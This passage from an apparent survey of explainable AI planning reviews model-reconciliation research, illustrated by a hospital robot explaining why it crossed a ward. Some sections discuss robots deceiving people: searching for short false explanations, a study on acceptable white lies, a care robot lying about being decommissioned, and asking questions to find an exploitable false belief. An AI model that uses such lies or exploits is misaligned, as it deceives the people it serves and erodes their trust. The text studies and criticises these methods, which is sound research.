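Chakraborti and colleagues tested their algorithms on three standard planning domains: BlocksWorld, Rover and Logistics. They created each observer's model by deleting random preconditions and effects from the robot's model. These simulated observers were therefore ignorant about actions but, unlike the nurse, never wrong about the situation. The researchers maintain that this difference does not affect the method. The table shows the range over four problems in each domain.

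| | BlocksWorld | Rover | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between the models | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Corrections, minimally complete | 2–3 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Search time (seconds) | 12–127 | 13–105 | 71–100 |
| Corrections, minimally monotonic | 3–5 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Search time (seconds) | 305–1,101 | 2,018–3,801 | 9–14 |

In BlocksWorld and Rover, a person would need to hear only a small part of what she had wrong. In Logistics she would need to hear nearly all of it, since almost every difference affected whether the plan looked optimal. How much shorter a minimal explanation is than the full list of differences therefore depends on the domain. The paper's rule of thumb is that minimally complete explanations are shorter than minimally monotonic ones, which are much shorter than the full list, but its figures support this only in BlocksWorld.

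In Rover and Logistics, a stable explanation was no longer than a minimally complete one. But in Rover it took about 20 times as long to find, and nearly 300 times as long on one problem. In Logistics it was quicker to find, because on most problems restoring any single mistake spoiled the plan, so the search ended almost at once.

Search time also rose steeply with the number of differences. On one BlocksWorld problem, finding a minimally complete explanation took 18.2 seconds with three differences, 109.4 with five, 600.1 with seven and 6,849.9 with ten. The last is nearly two hours, too long for a nurse waiting in a corridor. Another problem took only 48.4 seconds with ten differences, so the number of differences alone doesn't predict the time.

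The paper tests two ways of speeding this up. One is to start with corrections about actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the observer currently expects, because a correction that affects neither plan can't change which of them is better. This more than halved the time on two of the BlocksWorld problems but hardly changed it in the other domains. It only changes the order in which sets of the same size are tested, so the search still has to reject every set smaller than the solution.

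The other is to replace the optimality test with three quicker checks:

- The robot's plan works in the corrected model.
- Either the plan the observer originally expected no longer works, or the robot's plan has become cheaper.
- Every action in the robot's plan produces something that a later action or the goal requires.

On two Logistics problems, these checks accepted three corrections when five were necessary. They work particularly badly for complaints about norms. If the nurse expected the robot to take the lift, all three checks pass once she hears that the lift is out of order, even though the corridor is still open in her model.

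### Why the problem is hard, and faster methods

Better programming can't remove all of this difficulty. In *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022) show that the yes-or-no version of finding a minimal explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Solving a problem in this class means deciding whether some choice meets a condition in every possible case. Here, it means deciding whether some small set of corrections leaves no plan better than the robot's. Problems in the better-known class NP involve deciding only whether a choice exists that passes an easy check, and most computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ is strictly harder.

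Violation costs could make the problem harder, because a violation-free plan can beat the robot's even if it is much longer, for example a detour around the whole building. Without violation costs, if every action costs 1, a better plan must be shorter than the robot's, which limits how many plans there are to rule out. Deciding whether a plan of any length exists is PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder than deciding whether one exists within that limit. Deadlines help, because in the hospital nothing the robot does after 14:00 could make the delivery punctual.

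A method can be fast on typical problems even if it is slow in the worst case. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh, 2020) translates both models into propositional logic, along with the claim the observer doubts, such as "no shorter plan reaches the goal". An explanation is a set of statements from the robot's model that, together with what the observer already accepts, logically implies the claim.

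When a candidate explanation isn't enough, the algorithm adds as many of the robot's other statements as it can without proving the claim. Any successful explanation must include at least one of the statements left out, so the algorithm records those statements as a set. Its next candidate is a minimum hitting set, the smallest set that includes at least one member of every set recorded so far.

Applied to the hospital, where the claim is that no violation-free plan exists, the algorithm could run like this:

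1. It tries no corrections, which isn't enough. It can add 1, 2 and 4 without proving the claim, because the corridor may still be open. It records {3}.
2. It tries {3}, which isn't enough either. It can add 2 and 4 without proving the claim, because the lift may still work. It records {1}.
3. It tries {1, 3}, which proves the claim.

The algorithm never tests {2, 3} and would reject it if it did. When Vasileiou and colleagues apply their method to planning, the proof may use only statements from the robot's model, some of which the observer already shares. "The robot has no badge" isn't one of them, so the proof can't combine it with the lift's badge requirement to rule out the lift. Vasileiou and colleagues describe their smallest explanations as equivalent to minimally complete ones, but in this example their method gives the stable explanation and excludes the misleading one. It does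 so because, in the logic they use, adding statements never cancels a conclusion that already follows.

They compared their new algorithm with the 2017 search on 12 problems from the same three domains, introducing various errors into the observer's model and setting a time limit of 1,500 seconds. When they deleted several preconditions and effects from every action, the 2017 search ran out of time on all 12 problems, while the new algorithm solved each in 0.2 to 136.5 seconds. When the models differed less, the two were often about equally fast, and the 2017 search was sometimes faster. On one BlocksWorld problem, it took 9.5 seconds and the new algorithm took 125.

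The two methods count corrections differently. The 2017 search corrects general rules, such as "moving requires a tucked arm", whereas the logical version has a separate statement for each action at each time step. It can therefore explain why an action was impossible at a particular moment, but one general rule may become several statements. Vasileiou and colleagues also ran their algorithm on logic problems unrelated to planning. For one of these problems, the smallest explanation had 708 statements, which took only 92 seconds to compute but is too long for most people to want to read.

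In *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, Sarwar (2025) extends model reconciliation to systems that combine discrete actions with continuous quantities such as speed or water level. His method examines possible paths to the goal and uses linear programming to find an irreducible infeasible set for a path. This is a group of constraints that can't all hold at once but could if any one were dropped. If a detour takes 12 minutes and the deadline is in 10, those two facts form such a set. The set found may not be the smallest, since another irreducible set might contain fewer constraints.

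Sreedharan and Bercher (2026), in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, observe that most methods still search for corrections using blind breadth-first search and that the available heuristics are rudimentary. They propose translating the whole task into forms of planning for which solvers already exist. One is Stackelberg planning, in which a leader chooses the corrections and a follower responds by checking whether they amount to a valid explanation. This matches the two-sided structure behind the complexity result. It also seems well suited to norms, because the follower's task could be to find a violation-free plan, though they do not announce this application. Their other translation is into FOND planning, which handles actions with uncertain outcomes.

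Besch and colleagues avoid the search by using a language model to predict where a user and an assistive robot disagree, based on the user's question and the robot's data. This doesn't require an explicit model of the user, and it isn't limited to questions about whether a plan was optimal. But testing whether an explanation is complete requires planning in the observer's corrected model. Without that model, the robot can't check whether its corrections are enough or whether a smaller set would have been.

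### Explanations the robot knows to be false

All of these methods allow only corrections that agree with the robot's own model. Without that rule, the robot could sometimes give a false explanation that is shorter than any honest one. Suppose the lift and the back corridor both lie beyond the same working fire door. Falsely telling the nurse that the door was jammed would rule out both of her violation-free plans with one statement, while the shortest honest explanation has two corrections.

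In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues describe how a planner could find such lies by running the same search through models but allowing any change to the observer's beliefs, not only changes towards the robot's model. This search space is much larger, so they suggest that telling the truth may be computationally easier. The planner could narrow the search by only deleting things from the observer's model, or use a language model to invent plausible new facts.

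Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people recruited online whether a false explanation can be acceptable. Participants imagined a two-member team searching a building after an earthquake. In one scenario, a teammate who has only the original floor plan asks about a roundabout route. Rubble blocks the direct way in several places, and an honest explanation would have to list them all. Saying that a particular door is blocked would also explain the route, but it isn't true. Participants rated whether this false explanation was acceptable. In one group, both teammates were human. In the second, participants judged a robot that gave the explanation to a human, and in the third, they gave it to a robot themselves.

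Participants were fairly receptive to the white lie, especially when it was told to a robot, which about 60% favoured. We can't infer from that figure whether a robot may lie to a person. The approval disappeared when participants heard that the teammate would probably find out, except where the teammate was a robot. Answers clustered at both ends of the scale across all the scenarios, which also included other ways of manipulating a teammate. The pattern was almost the same whether a human or a robot was misleading a human.

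In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues summarize the research as showing that lay users are at least open to such deception if it is guaranteed to benefit the team. The 2018 answers look more divided, and they give little support for a robot lying to excuse a norm violation. Participants judged a thought experiment in which the lie saved time in an emergency and helped both teammates, and nobody had actually lied to them. A false story about a fire door mostly spares the robot a complaint, and it could keep staff away from a working exit. Sreedharan and colleagues add that the robot's own information may be wrong, and that people are likely to judge a robot that lied more harshly than one that made an honest mistake.

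Participants were much more comfortable with an explanation that was short and true. Instead of listing the rubble, the teammate could say that the left and right halves of the building weren't connected in the upper part of the map. This was accurate, although in the scenario the teammate hadn't worked out the route that way. Only 15% objected when a human said it to another human, and support was about ten points higher when the speaker was a robot. The hospital robot could likewise tell the nurse that every route avoiding the ward was closed, which shortens the explanation by abstraction, without lying.

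## Showing that no violation-free plan exists

In the hospital, the smallest honest explanation corrects the nurse's model by telling her that the lift is out of order and the back corridor is locked. Her corrected model contains no violation-free plan, but she still has to notice this. The definitions so far assume that she can plan as well as the robot's software. She can probably work it out with only two side routes, but in a building with forty doors, she might accept every correction and still suspect that the robot missed a violation-free route.

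Showing that no violation-free plan exists is harder than defending a single plan, which the observer can check step by step, or refuting a single foil, which takes only one impossible step. The claim covers every sequence of actions open to the robot, including ones that neither of them has thought of, so the robot can't establish it by going through examples. Once it has ruled out the lift and the corridor, she can still ask about the loading bay, and then about the path through the garden.

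### Making the norms part of the task

A planning task is unsolvable if no plan exists for it. The robot's claim that no violation-free plan exists can be stated as a claim that a task is unsolvable, if the task is to "deliver the medicine and violate no norm". In the hospital, deleting the actions "cross during the rest hour" and "deliver late" from the model builds the norms into the task. Every remaining plan is violation-free, so the task is unsolvable exactly when the robot's claim is true.

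Norms about whole sequences of events need more than deletions. Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues show how to build a constraint on plans into the planning model in *Why Can’t You Do That HAL?* (2019), the published version of *Why Couldn't You do that?*. Like Kasenberg and colleagues, they track each constraint with a state machine, but they also change the goal so that a plan succeeds only if the machine ends in a state that satisfies the constraint. The method works for constraints in temporal logic, among others.

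They use such constraints to represent what a user expects of a plan, so using them for norms extends the method to a case they didn't test. Their test problems are similar to that case, though. They made tasks in five standard planning domains unsolvable by forbidding the planner to bring about a condition that every plan needed, and a norm could forbid such a condition too.

Programs can already produce certificates of unsolvability for other programs to check. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that these certificates suit automatic verification better than human readers, and they based their own method on how people tend to divide a task into subgoals.

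### Naming the subgoal that the robot can't reach

Their explanation provides information about the task that the observer was missing and identifies a subgoal that every plan must achieve but that the robot can't reach.

The method starts from a list of fluents that the observer may not know about. Leaving a fluent out of the model means deleting it from the initial state, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of every action. With n fluents on the list, there are up to 2ⁿ versions of the task, and the most abstract one leaves out all n. Leaving out a fluent never removes a plan, so if an abstract version has no plan, adding fluents back to it cannot create one.

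1. Choose the level of detail. The method searches for the cheapest set of fluents that makes the task unsolvable once the observer knows about them. Each fluent's cost represents the effort of explaining it. In most cases this gives the most abstract version of the task that is still unsolvable.
2. Derive subgoals. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) defines landmarks as subgoals that every plan must achieve. In one of its examples, "the box is in the plane" is a landmark of a delivery task. An unsolvable version has no plans from which to derive useful landmarks, so the method takes them from a more abstract version that does. They still apply, because any plan for the detailed version would also be a plan for the abstract one.
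3. Find the first subgoal that the robot can't reach. The method tests the landmarks in order, and each test requires the robot to have achieved the earlier ones first. Testing each landmark separately wouldn't be enough, because a robot with a weak battery might be able to reach either of two rooms but not both. If every intermediate landmark passes, the method returns the final goal.
4. Give the observer the information from step 1 and the subgoal from step 3.

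In the paper's example, a rover has to collect a rock sample and a soil sample, then return to its starting point. The operator at mission control doesn't know that the ground around the rock is too rough to cross. The operator learns from the explanation which paths the rover can't use, and that it therefore can't reach the rock.

A subgoal can also be a list of alternatives, such as "A or B or C". If the list is long or hard to understand, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest adding a few sample plans and showing where each one fails.

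### The subgoal in the hospital

Suppose the fluents that the nurse may not know about are "the lift works", "the robot has a badge" and "the corridor is unlocked". Each can be included or left out, which gives eight versions of the task. The lift seems usable in any version that leaves out its state, and likewise for the corridor. Only the two versions that include both are unsolvable, and the more abstract of these leaves out the badge. Step 1 therefore selects the lift and the corridor, the same two corrections as before.

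For step 2, we can use the version that leaves out all three fluents. Every violation-free plan in this version has to pick up the medicine, leave the floor by the lift or the back corridor, and reach the patient before 14:00. The robot can pick up the medicine, so the first subgoal it can't reach is leaving the floor. It could tell the nurse, "To keep out of the ward and be on time, I had to leave this floor by the lift or the back corridor. The lift is out of order and the corridor is locked." This explanation also covers any other route she might think of, provided she accepts that there are only two ways off the floor.

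The choice of version affects the wording. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest moving up one level from the unsolvable version. If that level leaves out only the state of the lift, the corridor is already closed, and the landmark becomes "the robot is in the lift". This answer is valid but would sound odd to a nurse who asked about the corridor.

The method can't produce the misleading explanation from the previous section, which relied on the nurse's false belief that the robot has no badge. Explaining the badge to her now means telling her both that the lift requires one and that the robot has one, so she can see that the robot can still use the lift. Adding detail can also never make a ruled-out plan possible again, so the explanation stays valid when she learns about the other fluents on the list.

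These advantages depend on the strong assumption that the observer's model is the robot's model with things missing. The nurse doesn't quite fit this assumption, because she falsely believes that the robot has no badge. Her mistake doesn't matter as long as she also believes that the lift doesn't require one. But the method would fail for a nurse who imagined a second lift, because no simplified copy of the robot's model contains an action that the full model lacks. She could accept the whole explanation and still have a violation-free plan in her own model.

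### Starting from the observer's suggestion

Most observers have some alternative in mind, but few can describe it in full. The operator might ask why the rover doesn't collect the rock from one place and the soil from another, without mentioning a route or an order. Sreedharan and colleagues treat this as a partial plan, a collection of actions that the plan must include, possibly with restrictions on their order. Any number of other actions can come before, between and after them. The method adds the partial plan to the task as a constraint and then follows the same steps.

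Suppose the nurse asks why the robot didn't take the lift. The task is now to deliver the medicine without a violation and to ride the lift on the way. To see that this task is unsolvable, she only needs to know that the lift is out of order. That fact rules out every plan that includes a lift ride, but it doesn't rule out plans that use the corridor. To show that no violation-free plan exists, the robot has to run the method without requiring a lift ride.

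The method also helps the second nurse, who knows all the facts and asks why the robot didn't wait. Her suggestion requires the robot to cross the ward after the rest hour. It could cross then, but it could not reach the patient before 14:00 afterwards. The method returns this unreachable subgoal, which is the whole explanation because she has no false beliefs to correct.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on five problems in each of eight domains, and it solved all 40 within the 100-minute time limit. The table compares the size of each explanation with the size of the whole model, both measured roughly by the number of places where the relevant fluents appear. The last three domains come from a 2016 competition on detecting unsolvable tasks.

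| Domain | Average time (seconds) | Size of explanation | Size of whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 8 | 11.6 | 30.2 |
| Satellite | 19 | 6 | 43.6 |
| Depots | 20 | 13 | 51 |
| Storage | 50 | 20 | 55.8 |
| Rover | 264 | 7.5 | 15.75 |
| Bottleneck | 504 | 60.8 | 66.2 |
| Over-TPP | 1,066 | 842.8 | 881.2 |
| Over-Rover | 2,047 | 29.8 | 92.6 |

In the five domains where the researchers added a prohibition themselves, the explanation was less than half the size of the model. In Bottleneck and Over-TPP, it was nearly as large as the model, so abstraction barely reduced the amount the observer had to understand. Some tasks may be unsolvable for reasons that involve almost every part of them. The figures also exclude any difficulty in choosing the fluents, because the researchers fixed a list of three to eight per domain in advance.

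### Replanning with the suggestion

A robot can instead plan with the observer's suggestion and show the result. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* turns the foil into a constraint, adds it to the planning model and runs the planner again. Since the constraint only restricts the model, any plan the planner finds also solves the original task.

Krarup, Lindner and colleagues apply this to ethics in *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*. In their example, a care robot is trying to get an elderly man, Frank, to exercise. It can beg him, or it can lie and say that it will be decommissioned unless he stays healthy. If a moderator asks why it lied instead of begging, the planner has to find a plan that includes begging and excludes lying. The system then compares the two plans under a principle the moderator chooses. Under a rule against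 inherently bad actions, it reports that the original plan was impermissible because lying is bad and that the new plan is permissible, so a better plan was available.

In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, the planner has to satisfy the principle as well as the suggestion. There are three principles, and each changes the planning model in its own way:

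- Deontology permits a plan if it contains no inherently bad actions. The system deletes those actions, just as the hospital robot's task lost "cross during the rest hour".
- The do-no-harm principle permits a plan if it doesn't cause any bad fact that holds at the end. Extra fluents record which bad facts the plan has produced.
- Utilitarianism permits a plan if no reachable state is better than the one it ends in. The system looks for a plan that ends in the best state, then the next best, and so on.

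If the restricted model has no plan, no permissible plan follows the suggestion. The system then drops the principle, keeps the suggestion and plans again to show what is wrong with the resulting plan. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. No plan that includes pulling the lever satisfies the do-no-harm principle. Without the principle, the planner finds a plan that includes pulling the lever, and the system explains that this plan is impermissible because it causes a person's death.

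When the nurse asks why the robot didn't wait, this procedure first finds no permissible plan. It then drops the principle and finds a plan that delivers the medicine late. Under deontology, neither this plan nor crossing the ward is worse, because both include a bad action and are therefore impermissible. A robot that had to violate some norm needs a principle that allows for degrees, such as utilitarianism. If punctual delivery is worth 10 and disturbing the patients is worth −1, utilitarianism ranks crossing the ward, which ends in a state worth 9, above waiting, which ends in a state worth 0.

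Dropping the principle doesn't help answer the nurse who asks about the lift, because the lift would still be broken. The planner again finds no plan, so the system has nothing to compare. Sarwar gives an example of this problem in which a user asks whether a car could complete its journey in fewer than four actions. No such plan exists, so the lists of added and removed actions are unavailable and the difference in cost is infinite. The user can conclude only that there is no shorter plan.

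### Obstacles and consequences

Replanning therefore works well when the observer's suggestion is possible but has bad consequences, while unreachable subgoals work well when something prevents it. A robot could try replanning first and look for an unreachable subgoal only if no plan exists even without the norms.

Either method can prove that no violation-free plan exists, provided the planner is guaranteed to find a plan if one exists and has time to finish. With replanning, the proof is the failed attempt to plan with the principle in place. The plan that the system finds after dropping the principle is weaker evidence because it shows only one way of following the suggestion, and a critical nurse may reply that the robot chose a bad one on purpose. To answer her, the planner would have to find the plan with the lowest violation cost among those that follow her suggestion.

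Replanning usually takes one or two planner runs per question. The exception is utilitarianism, where the system may have to try a great many combinations of facts, and their number doubles with every fluent. Finding an unreachable subgoal takes many runs, first to choose the level of detail and then to test the landmarks. Most of these runs stop as soon as they find a plan. But each of the two searches ends only when the planner proves a task unsolvable, which can be slow because it must rule out every possible plan.

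With a subgoal, the observer must also accept another claim about all plans, that they all need the subgoal. She can easily see this when there are two ways off a floor, but in the building with forty doors she may doubt it as much as she doubted the original claim.

A subgoal also doesn't explain why the robot crossed the ward. Deleting the action "cross during the rest hour" makes the ward as impassable as the locked corridor, so the explanation leaves out that crossing was the smaller violation. One remedy would be to set a limit on violation cost instead of ruling out every violation. If the task "deliver the medicine with a violation cost below 1" is also unsolvable, crossing was the least bad option. Sreedharan and colleagues mention cost limits as future work, but note that leaving fluents out of the model can change what actions cost. For example, a model without the time of day can't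 distinguish crossing during the rest hour from crossing after it.

A third kind of answer names the norms that conflict. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler et al., 2026) describes a system that lets users ask why a task is unsolvable and how to make it solvable. It answers the first question with minimal unsolvable subsets, which are sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, although a plan exists if any one of them is dropped. It answers the second with minimal correction sets, which are groups of goals whose removal makes the task solvable, when removing only part of the group would not. In the paper's example, parents want to go shopping, cook dinner and take their children to a match, but dinner and the match are both in the evening. Those two goals form the unsolvable subset, and dropping either one makes the task solvable.

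Goals in this system can be rules such as "never bring the kids shopping", so norms could be written as goals. In the hospital, the rest hour and the deadline would form the only unsolvable subset. The nurse would learn from this which norms the robot had to choose between, but she would still believe that it could have satisfied both by using the lift.

### Waypoints in continuous settings

So far the robot's world has changed only in discrete steps, but a real robot's battery drains continuously. In *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems*, Sarwar and Ray (2025) look for unreachable subgoals in hybrid systems, which combine discrete steps with continuous quantities. They represent such a system as a graph of locations. Each location has equations for how the quantities change, and each connection has conditions the quantities must meet.

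Their method first ignores the quantities. It lists every path from the start to the goal up to a maximum number of steps, and finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of locations that appears in the same order in every path. These locations are the inevitable waypoints. It then restores the quantities and checks the waypoints in order until it finds one that the system can't reach.

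In one example, a rover on a grid of 25 cells has to collect soil and rock and then drive to its base. Mountains and craters block so many cells that every path of the permitted length passes through the same seven waypoints. The battery holds 10 units. Most cells use one unit, the two sampling cells use two, and slopes use three. The rover can reach the first five waypoints but not the sixth, which comes just after two slopes. An engineer can infer that the battery is too small for the climb.

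The argument is the same as for abstraction, since ignoring the battery can only add paths. But the result is weaker because it covers only plans up to a maximum number of steps. In one warehouse problem, the method found six waypoints when plans could have up to 12 steps but only four when they could have up to 17, because longer paths could avoid the other two. An observer who has a long detour in mind can fairly object that a waypoint is inevitable only for short plans. Raising the limit requires more computation. In the rover problem, raising it from 12 steps to 20 increased the number of paths from 3 to 34,361, although the whole computation still took under four seconds.

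The method also needs an intermediate location that every path shares, and the hospital has none. One route goes through the lift and the other through the corridor, so they share only the pharmacy and the patient's room. The method would report that the robot can't reach the patient's room without a violation, which is the claim the nurse disputed. Two of the six benchmark domains had the same problem. A landmark of the form "the lift or the corridor" avoids it.

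Sarwar and Ray don't model what the listener already believes. Sarwar, Ray and Banerjee (2023) model these beliefs in *Explaining Unsolvability of Planning Problems in Hybrid Systems with Model Reconciliation*, using the sets of incompatible constraints described in the previous section. However, they explain failures path by path and don't look for an obstacle common to all paths.

Classical planning has finitely many states, so an exhaustive search will eventually find a plan or show that none exists. This guarantee doesn't extend to continuous settings, because no algorithm can decide for every hybrid system whether a plan exists. Sarwar points out that when a planner for such a system returns nothing, the task may be unsolvable or the planner may have failed to find a plan. Some restricted classes are decidable, such as timed automata, in which the only continuous quantities are clocks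 that all run at the same rate. However, adding even one stopwatch, a clock that can pause, makes the problem undecidable.

A partial solution is to loosen the numerical conditions and equations by a small amount δ. Every plan for the original system also works in the loosened one. So if the loosened system can't reach the goal within k steps, neither can the original, and programs can often check this even where the exact question is undecidable. If the loosened system can reach the goal, the check doesn't settle whether the original can. A robot using this check can tell the nurse that no violation-free plan of up to k steps exists, but it can't rule out a longer one.

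## When the robot must guess what the observer believes

The robot chooses its corrections by planning in its estimate of the nurse's model. If the estimate is wrong, an explanation can pass every test and still fail to convince her. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, the original work treated the observer's model as known. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) still assumes that the robot has a model of the observer, though only an approximate one.

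### What a wrong guess does

Suppose the robot thinks the nurse is wrong only about the lift. It tells her the lift is out of order, and its estimate of her model then allows no violation-free plan. But she also thinks the corridor was open, so she still believes the robot could have avoided the ward, and the robot doesn't know why she is still unhappy.

The robot can also correct a mistaken belief that the observer never held. If she locked the corridor herself, she doesn't need to be told that it is locked. This is a smaller problem, but Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, warn that redundant information can annoy people and may reduce their trust in the robot.

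A wrong guess about what the observer believes is more harmful when the explanation depends on it. The misleading explanation from earlier, that the corridor is locked and the lift needs a badge, works only if the nurse thinks the robot has no badge. If she has noticed its badge, she will conclude that the robot could have taken the lift.

Watching the nurse work won't necessarily help. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues point out that people's behaviour reveals the model they use for themselves, M^H, and not what they expect of the robot. A nurse who walks through the back corridor every day may be using her own key, so her route doesn't show whether she thinks the robot can go that way.

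### One explanation for every possible nurse

The 2018 paper represents the observer's beliefs with an annotated model, in which some statements are certain and others are only possible. For example, an action can have possible preconditions and effects, and the initial state can contain possible facts. Each possible statement f has a probability p(f) that the observer believes it. With k possible statements, there are 2ᵏ versions of her model, and the probability of each version is

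P(version) = Π p(f) · Π (1 − p(f)),

where the first product covers the possible statements that the version includes and the second covers those it leaves out.

The robustness of an explanation is the total probability of the versions in which it makes the robot's plan optimal. An explanation with a robustness of 1 is called conformant, and it works whichever version is correct.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to the nurse thinking the lift works and, independently, 0.5 to her thinking the corridor is open. It is sure that she knows everything else. Telling her only that the lift is out of order has a robustness of 0.5, because it fails whenever she thinks the corridor is open. Telling her only that the corridor is closed has a robustness of 0.2, and telling her both has a robustness of 1.

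Testing an explanation in every version would be slow, so Sreedharan and colleagues test it in only two. The easiest version includes every possible fact and helpful effect, but none of the possible preconditions, harmful effects or extra goals. The hardest version is the opposite. If the robot's plan works in the hardest version, it works in all of them. Any plan that works in another version also works in the easiest one, so if no plan in the easiest version is better than the robot's, no plan in any other version is better either.

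For a complaint that a violation was avoidable, the easiest version is enough. If it contains no violation-free plan, neither does any other version.

In the 2018 tests, this shortcut saved no time when there were two versions of the observer's model. With 16 versions, it took 292 seconds, while finding a separate explanation for each version took 936 seconds.

Stable explanations are also useful when the robot has a complete list of the nurse's possible mistakes but doesn't know which ones she makes. A conformant explanation then has to work whichever corrections she already knows, which is also the definition of a stable explanation. In the hospital, the four possible mistakes give 16 possible nurses, and saying that the lift is out of order and the corridor is locked works for all of them. It may not work for a nurse whose mistake isn't on the list.

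The same method can explain one plan to several people at once, a problem that *Explanations as Model Reconciliation* also addresses. The method treats beliefs that everyone holds as certain and beliefs that only some people hold as possible. In a search-and-rescue example, a commander outside a damaged building is wrong about two paths, and a colleague inside is wrong about the same two and a third. Three corrections explain the robot's route to both, although the commander needs only two.

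Merging people's beliefs can also produce a combination of beliefs that no one holds. For example, two nurses might both know that the lift needs a badge and that the corridor is locked. One thinks the lift works but the robot has no badge, while the other knows that the lift is out of order and the robot has a badge. Neither sees a plan that avoids the violation. But the easiest version of the merged model contains both a working lift and a badge, so the robot would give both nurses an unnecessary explanation about the lift.

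### Asking before explaining

The robot could instead ask a question and tailor its explanation to the answer. Suppose it knows that the nurse has exactly one false belief. She is either the "lift nurse", who thinks the lift works, or the "corridor nurse", who thinks the corridor is open.

| | To the lift nurse | To the corridor nurse |
|---|---|---|
| One explanation for both | The lift is out of order and the corridor is locked | The lift is out of order and the corridor is locked |
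| A question first | Do you think the lift works? (Yes.) It's out of order | Do you think the lift works? (No.) The corridor is locked |

The explanation that works for either nurse contains two corrections, one of which the listener already knows. If the robot asks first, it needs to give only one correction, but it still has to say two things, the question and the correction, and the nurse has to reply. Asking therefore doesn't shorten the conversation when there are only two possible nurses.

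Asking first shortens the exchange when there are more closed routes. If there were eight, and the nurse was equally likely to be wrong about any one of them, an explanation covering every case would need eight corrections. Asking about one route at a time would take 4.4 questions on average, plus one correction. An open question, such as "Which way did you think I could go?", might identify the route immediately. But if she could be wrong about several routes, learning about one would leave the others unresolved.

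The wording of the question also matters. If the robot asks the nurse in the lift example, "Did you know that the lift is out of order?", it has already told her that it is, and has nothing to add if she says no. The robot in the 2018 paper's example also asks this kind of question, when it asks a commander whether she is aware that a path has collapsed.

Sreedharan and colleagues use the term "conditional explanation" for a plan of what to ask and explain. Their algorithm builds a tree in which each question branches into the two possible answers. The cost of a question is the lower of the two branch costs plus γ times the higher, where γ is between 0 and 1. A low γ favours questions that might end the conversation immediately, even if the other answer would require a long explanation.

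They also describe a faster "anytime" method, in which the robot makes assumptions about the observer's beliefs during the search and checks them with her once it has found an explanation. If an assumption is wrong, the robot continues searching.

They compared the three methods on 15 problems from BlocksWorld, Logistics and Rover, using simulated observers who answered every question correctly. The table shows averages per problem, and for the anytime method it counts only the first explanation found.

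| | One explanation for every version | Conditional | Anytime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Corrections | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Time (seconds) | 69 | 113 | 17 |

Over all 15 problems, the conditional method used 25 questions to avoid seven corrections. That is a poor trade if answering a question takes about as much effort as hearing a correction. It would look better if observers already knew more of what the robot planned to tell them.

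The robot can also use questions to find a false belief to exploit. It could ask whether the nurse thinks it has a badge and, if she says no, tell her that the lift needs one.

### Learning from people's reactions

These methods need a list of things the observer might be wrong about. A robot with no idea what those are could list every conceivable belief, but Sreedharan and colleagues doubt in their book that this would produce concise explanations.

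In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019), the robot learns to predict which of its steps will puzzle people and how hearing particular facts changes this. It does so without an explicit model of the observer's beliefs.

In their example, a warehouse robot carries packages to a chute but sometimes detours to its docking station. A new employee doesn't know that the station also inspects fragile boxes. The robot has a list of messages it could give her, such as "fragile boxes need to be inspected at station 1". To collect training data, researchers give people a random selection of these messages, show them the robot's steps, and ask whether each step makes sense. A classifier then learns a function L(step, m), which is 1 if people given the messages m would say the step makes sense and 0 if they wouldn't.

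When the robot has to explain a series of steps, it chooses the set of messages m that minimizes

C(m) + α · Σ_i (1 − L(step_i, m)).

C(m) is the penalty for communicating the messages, and the sum counts the steps that would still seem puzzling. The number α determines how much the robot will say to make one more step acceptable.

In the hospital, researchers could tell nurses about the lift, the corridor, both or neither, then record how they react to the robot entering the ward. If most nurses are wrong about both routes, the classifier will learn that they accept the robot's entry only after hearing about both. The robot can make this prediction without planning in anyone's model.

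The 2019 paper tests whether a classifier can learn such reactions, first from simulated observers and then from people recruited online. The approach assumes that the person receiving the explanation has similar beliefs to the people who provided the training data. A mixture of lift nurses and corridor nurses breaks this assumption. After hearing only about the lift, one group would accept the step and the other would not, so the classifier couldn't predict what a particular nurse needs to hear. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest dividing users into groups, training a classifier for each group, and using a new user's reactions to work out which group she belongs to.

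The basic classifier also evaluates each step in isolation, which could be a problem for norms. A nurse may accept that the robot crossed the ward only if it had already tried the lift. A classifier that takes earlier steps into account reached 80% accuracy in one extension of the warehouse example, where the observer expected the robot to visit two places.

A more basic difficulty is that the classifier learns whether people accept a step, but not why. A nurse who thinks the robot has no badge will be satisfied to hear that the lift needs one, so nothing in the classifier's training favours the real explanation. The paper points out that the messages don't have to be true. Restricting them to facts in the robot's model would rule out plain lies, but would still allow the misleading message about the lift. The question researchers ask also matters, since a nurse can find the robot's short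 cut through the ward understandable and still think it should have gone another way.

### Proposing corrections and using the reply

With the method of Ho and Tran (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, the robot discovers what the observer believes by trying to explain its plan. In each round, it sends her a proposal consisting of its plan and a set of corrections, which is empty at first. She gives one of four replies:

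- She accepts, because the robot's plan is among the best in her corrected model.
- She already knew some of the corrections, and she identifies them.
- The robot's plan doesn't work in her corrected model, and she names the action that fails and the condition responsible.
- She has a better plan, and she describes it.

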